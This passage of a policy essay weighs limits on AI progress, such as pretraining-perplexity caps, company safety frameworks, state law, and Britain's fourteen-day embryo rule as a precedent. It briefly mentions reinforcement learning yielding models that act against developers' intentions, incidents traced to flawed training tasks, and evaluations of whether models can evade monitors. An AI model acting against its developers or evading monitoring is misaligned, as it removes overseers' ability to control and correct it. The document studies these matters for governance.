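*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
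| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

He also thought the measure was easy to game. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that he argued a company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no drawback. He also argued that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

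A company could game a limit based on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, which would rank it as the worst model in the world. This trick would be easy to spot, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, which auditors could find only by reading a company's training code and data.

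They support the proposal anyway, as one part of a larger scheme, because a flawed common standard would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve it later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

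Pachocki had anticipated Kaplan's first objection. He had listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own idea and had proposed using perplexity together with "other measurements". Deciding where to put the limit is harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, even a precise perplexity limit gives little indication of how dangerous a model at that limit would be.

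Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a number or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still be a limit. But until companies agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, nobody can tell whether one of them has crossed the threshold.

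Kaplan would rather track a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear than how well a model predicts text. Someone would still have to set a threshold for each.

### Outside evaluators and state law

Outside evaluators can check a company's measurements and publicly disagree with its judgement. Kaplan wants auditors to work inside AI companies, because outsiders often cannot use the most capable models. In one such arrangement, begun in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

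The companies' own frameworks require less outside review. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, which its models had not met when the company introduced the rule in February, although it was already running trial reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls that version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". An evaluator with full access can report that a model helps novices more than the company believed, but the company still decides whether that is too much help, unless a government does.

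Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

State law makes these frameworks partly binding, because California can fine a large developer that does not follow its published safety plan. But the company writes the plan and chooses the thresholds, and it may change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. Anthropic also says it meets these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state cannot necessarily enforce the promises in its better-known policy.

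Kaplan also said in the reply that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models fall below the compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

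## The fourteen-day rule as a precedent for limits on AI

Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) presents Britain's handling of embryo research as a model for governing AI. She draws on three precedents, which TIME lists as the space race, IVF and embryo research, and the internet. Princeton University Press's page for the book describes her as a former political adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister who spent many years as Google DeepMind's global head of policy. She told TIME that "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone."

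Harding argues that Mary Warnock's committee drew clear moral lines and turned them into workable rules, and that the certainty of those rules encouraged investment. Some 400,000 IVF babies have since been born in Britain. She concludes that regulation need not prevent innovation.

How convincing this is depends on what British regulation is compared with. Licensing plainly helped British science more than the total ban that the Commons supported in 1985 would have. It is harder to show that rules produced the industry when the comparison is the United States, where private clinics grew with little regulation and no national law. Franklin partly supports Harding, since she thinks repeated public and parliamentary debate gave British researchers conditions that were "stable and predictable". But in BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*,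 Danielle Hamm of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that Britain now risks "falling behind" if these same rules do not keep up with the science.

### Calls for a Warnock-style commission

The comparison is older than Harding's book. The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, records that a minister, Matt Hancock, had cited the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) as an example for a planned centre on data ethics. The report also quotes evidence from a different Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who said that Warnock's committee had "settled public opinion" and allowed Britain to benefit from the technology.

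Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Lords committee, says in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the committee recommended the Warnock approach and that "sadly it has not been followed". The committee was more cautious in its passage on the HFEA, where it warned the government not to create a regulator inadvertently but accepted that the plans might serve as a blueprint for a regulator if Britain ever needed one.

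Baroness Harding returned to the idea in a debate on 8 January 2026. She praised the work of the government's AI Security Institute but said that it studied what models do, not what they should do (*AI Systems*, 2026). She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work out a moral framework, and then a legal one. On 26 January she asked the government for a commission on superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied by describing the Institute's research and did not say whether there would be a commission (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

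Three days later the Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI, and two speakers used the precedent for different purposes. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who wanted an international moratorium, used the fourteen-day limit as his example, admiring it because Warnock had thought through the moral question before the technology arrived. Lord Tarassenko's example was the inquiry that produced the limit. He said a moratorium "would be unenforceable", according to Parallel Parliament, and supported Baroness Harding's commission instead. An AI commission could be worth having even if it never recommended a limit.

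In an earlier speech, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, Lord Holmes attributed public acceptance of IVF to the Warnock committee's engagement with the public, and wanted something similar for AI. He also asked ministers to reconsider their refusal to define autonomous weapons, because he thought it hard to plan for something without a meaningful definition.

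These speakers made the British story tidier than it was:

- **Timing.** Baroness Harding and Hunt said that embryos could then survive in a laboratory for only about two days. The real figure was about a week. Hunt also said that Warnock's work on IVF came long before science made it possible, but Louise Brown was four years old when the committee was appointed. The limit on research did come before scientists could easily reach it.
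- **Public opinion.** The Warnock report did not settle the argument. MPs voted for a ban seven months later, and Parliament did not approve the research until 1990.
- **Engagement.** Later newspaper stories about healthy IVF babies may have done as much as the committee's consultation to change people's minds.

A commission that took two years to report and a law that took another six would be slow for AI, where "frontier" took on its current policy meaning only in 2023.

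### Objections to the precedent

Some reviewers doubted how much Verity Harding's history could teach. The subheading of Aylett's Morning Star review, *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, calls the book useful but criticises its "political blindness". Aylett also writes about how "we" might deal with AI, and the quotation marks raise the fair question of who would decide. A reviewer on Nordot complained that the historical comparisons take up most of the book before it reaches the present.

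Geography is a bigger problem for limits on AI. Parliament could regulate embryo research in Britain because the embryos were in British laboratories. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in the exchange on 26 January, a viscount pointed out that companies can develop AI almost anywhere, so rules on superintelligence would have to be global. In the later debate, which Westminster Brief also covered, another peer argued that superintelligent AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that a one-sided moratorium would help countries such as North Korea. Both objections apply to any attempt to copy the fourteen-day rule in one country, though neither peer was criticising Warnock.

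Other countries adopted the rule, and Cavaliere counted more than a dozen with a fourteen-day limit in law. But they risked less than a government that restricts AI, because they would not be in danger if another country allowed embryos to grow for twenty days. A government that restricts AI has to worry about what less cautious governments might build.

Franklin thinks the regulation of IVF has lessons for other fields, but she calls Britain the exception to a global pattern in which fertility markets grow fast and policy develops slowly. She describes lasting public consensus as "a difficult and rare achievement". Britain's method has rarely worked for embryos elsewhere, so it may not transfer easily to AI.

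### The two terms and their limits

Hunt, Holmes and both Hardings compare ways of making policy. Comparing the terms "pre-embryo" and "frontier model" is a separate exercise, and most of its conclusions are inferences from the two histories.

| Question | Embryo research | AI | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spread the term? | A licensing body set up by a research funder and a medical college | Researchers, many of them at AI companies, then companies and governments | Inference |
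| Does the limit claim a natural dividing line? | Yes, the primitive streak, with a fixed day as a backstop | Not for a compute threshold; partly for a capability threshold | Inference |
| What did it cost when set? | Few experiments that anyone could then do | Mainly reports and safety plans, with some costly safeguards | Baroness Harding and Hunt on setting limits early; inference on cost |
| Who can move it? | Parliament | Legislatures, the European Commission or the companies | Inference |
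| Who enforces it? | The HFEA and the criminal courts | Public authorities for laws, companies for their own promises | Inference |

The two cases are most alike in who spread the terms. People with a stake in embryo research promoted "pre-embryo", and people at AI companies helped give "frontier" its policy meaning. Both groups had expert knowledge as well as an interest, so their involvement is a reason to examine the terms but doesn't prove that the terms are misleading.

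The terms have opposite effects, however. "Pre-embryo" took the first two weeks out of a class that many people wanted to protect, whereas "frontier model" puts some systems into a class with extra duties. A scientist who persuaded people to say "pre-embryo" made her own research easier to defend, while a company that calls its product a frontier model may bring more regulation on itself. The company may also gain prestige, or rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but the accusation that the term is self-serving is weaker than it was for "pre-embryo".

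The term "frontier model" excludes some models, such as specialised ones, but those remain subject to ordinary law. A narrow legal meaning of "embryo" could have left most laboratory embryos outside the licensing rules.

Parliament avoided that by keeping the broad meaning, so "pre-embryo" never determined what the Act covered. If the word had any effect, it was on how people thought about the research. California and New York wrote "frontier model" into law, where it determines which companies have to act, even if nobody finds the term persuasive.

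The threshold of 10^26 operations is openly a convention, and nobody claims that anything special happens inside a model at that point. It is therefore less likely than the primitive streak to make a political choice look like a scientific finding. Capability thresholds are closer to the streak because they refer to a real change in what a model can do, though a gradual one.

Another difference is that the fourteen-day rule requires scientists to stop, whereas a developer that passes 10^26 operations may continue if it publishes certain information and reports incidents. The closer equivalent was Anthropic's original promise to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed.

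### Moral status and acceptable risk

The embryo dispute was about how people may treat embryos, whereas the AI dispute is largely about what a model may do to people. The Warnock committee did give the embryo a special status, so Prospect is only partly right that the committee "intentionally ducked" the question of the embryo's moral status. In a speech forty years later, the chief executive of the HFEA argued that Warnock had only named society's existing understanding that an embryo deserves some protection because it could become a person.

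Evidence can do more to settle a dispute about risk. If careful trials showed that a model gave would-be attackers no useful help, many people who wanted to restrict it for fear of such help would change their minds. By contrast, no discovery about the primitive streak would have satisfied the three members of the Warnock committee who opposed all research. But evidence cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, and in Britain nobody has decided. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks as the first gap in British policy.

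Cavaliere values the fourteen-day limit as a compromise that respects people who disagree and helps keep public trust. A commission on AI might seek a similar compromise between people who disagree about risk, but it would be harder to accept. Opponents of embryo research believed it wronged embryos, but did not think it endangered their own lives. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe would, by compromising, be agreeing to a risk to herself and everyone else.

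### How fast the limits began to matter

The Warnock committee chose its fourteen-day limit more than thirty years before scientists came close to growing a normally developing embryo for that long. By contrast, Anthropic published its first capability thresholds in September 2023, and twenty months later it could no longer rule out that a model had passed one of them.

The long gap gave Britain time to build a regulator, amend the Act and get used to the rule before it stopped many experiments. Scientists have had good reasons to want a longer limit since 2016, but it has not changed. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. The important difference is probably that embryologists had to persuade Parliament to change the rule, while Anthropic could revise its own policy.

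Setting a limit early, as Baroness Harding and Hunt recommend, therefore makes it easier to agree on but does not make it last. For the limit to last, the people it restricts must also have no control over it by the time it begins to hinder them.

The measure itself can also become unreliable when scientists find another way to reach the same result, as has happened in both fields. Embryo models grown from stem cells do not follow an embryo's normal timetable, so the number of days is a poor guide to how far they have developed. AI models can become more capable without more training computation.

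### Who should be able to move a limit

This makes it risky to fix every detail in an Act. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Parliament leave AI thresholds largely to competent authorities with enough resources, because the technology changes so fast. Britain's embryo regulator, the HFEA, has a similar complaint about its own Act. Its paper for its advisory group on legal reform, *The regulation of scientific developments part 1* (2022), calls the Act "overly prescriptive" in places. It gives the example of mitochondrial donation, a treatment to prevent inherited disease, for which the Act specifies a particular technique. The paper notes that other sectors have tended to put broad principles in the statute and leave the detail to regulations or guidance.

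Rigid law is slow to update. The HFEA asked the government in 2023 to modernise parts of the Act, and a writer in PoliticsHome later complained that ministers had still not formally replied. But that rigidity also makes the fourteen-day rule reassuring, because neither scientists nor their regulator can quietly extend it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has proposed a thirty-day legal maximum for embryo research, with a specific limit for each project within it. An AI law could borrow that structure. Legislators would decide which harms are unacceptable and set an outer limit, and a regulator would update the tests and technical thresholds below it. This would work only if the regulator had access to information inside the AI companies.

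Britain has no such regulator for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the country lacks, among other things, statutory access to models and a power to stop dangerous activity. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

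The politics also differ. British scientists had good reason to accept the bargain Franklin describes, supervision in return for permission, because MPs had just voted to ban their work. AI companies have less need of a bargain because they already build and sell their models and the American government's order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licences. A commission that copied Warnock's reasoning might therefore still lack the pressure that turned that reasoning into law.

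### Restating a claim about frontier models

The restatement test replaces a disputed term with what it stands for. For the sentence "Frontier models need special safety rules because they could cause a catastrophe," the result depends on what the speaker means by "frontier model."

| Meaning | The sentence restated | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| California's | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations need special safety rules because they could cause a catastrophe. | Whether that much training makes a catastrophe likely enough to justify the rules, and why a model just below the line needs none |
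| Most advanced | The most capable general-purpose models need special safety rules because they could cause a catastrophe. | Whether today's leading models are that dangerous, and whether a dangerous model becomes safe when a better one overtakes it |
| Dangerous | General-purpose models that might threaten public safety need special safety rules because they could cause a catastrophe. | Which models these are, since the reason now nearly repeats the definition |

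The first two versions hold up as arguments, but both need evidence about danger and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The third sounds the most convincing, mainly because the term almost implies the conclusion. But someone who counts operations to establish that a model is "frontier", and then argues as if this had shown the model to be dangerous, has changed the meaning of "frontier" partway through the argument.

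The mistake closest to the one about pre-embryos is the reverse inference, that a model needs no special rules because it is not a frontier model. Under California's definition, this reasoning would exempt some of the most advanced models of 2026 because their developer trained them with less computation. The state's legislators avoided this mistake by acknowledging in the Act that other models might one day need a law too.
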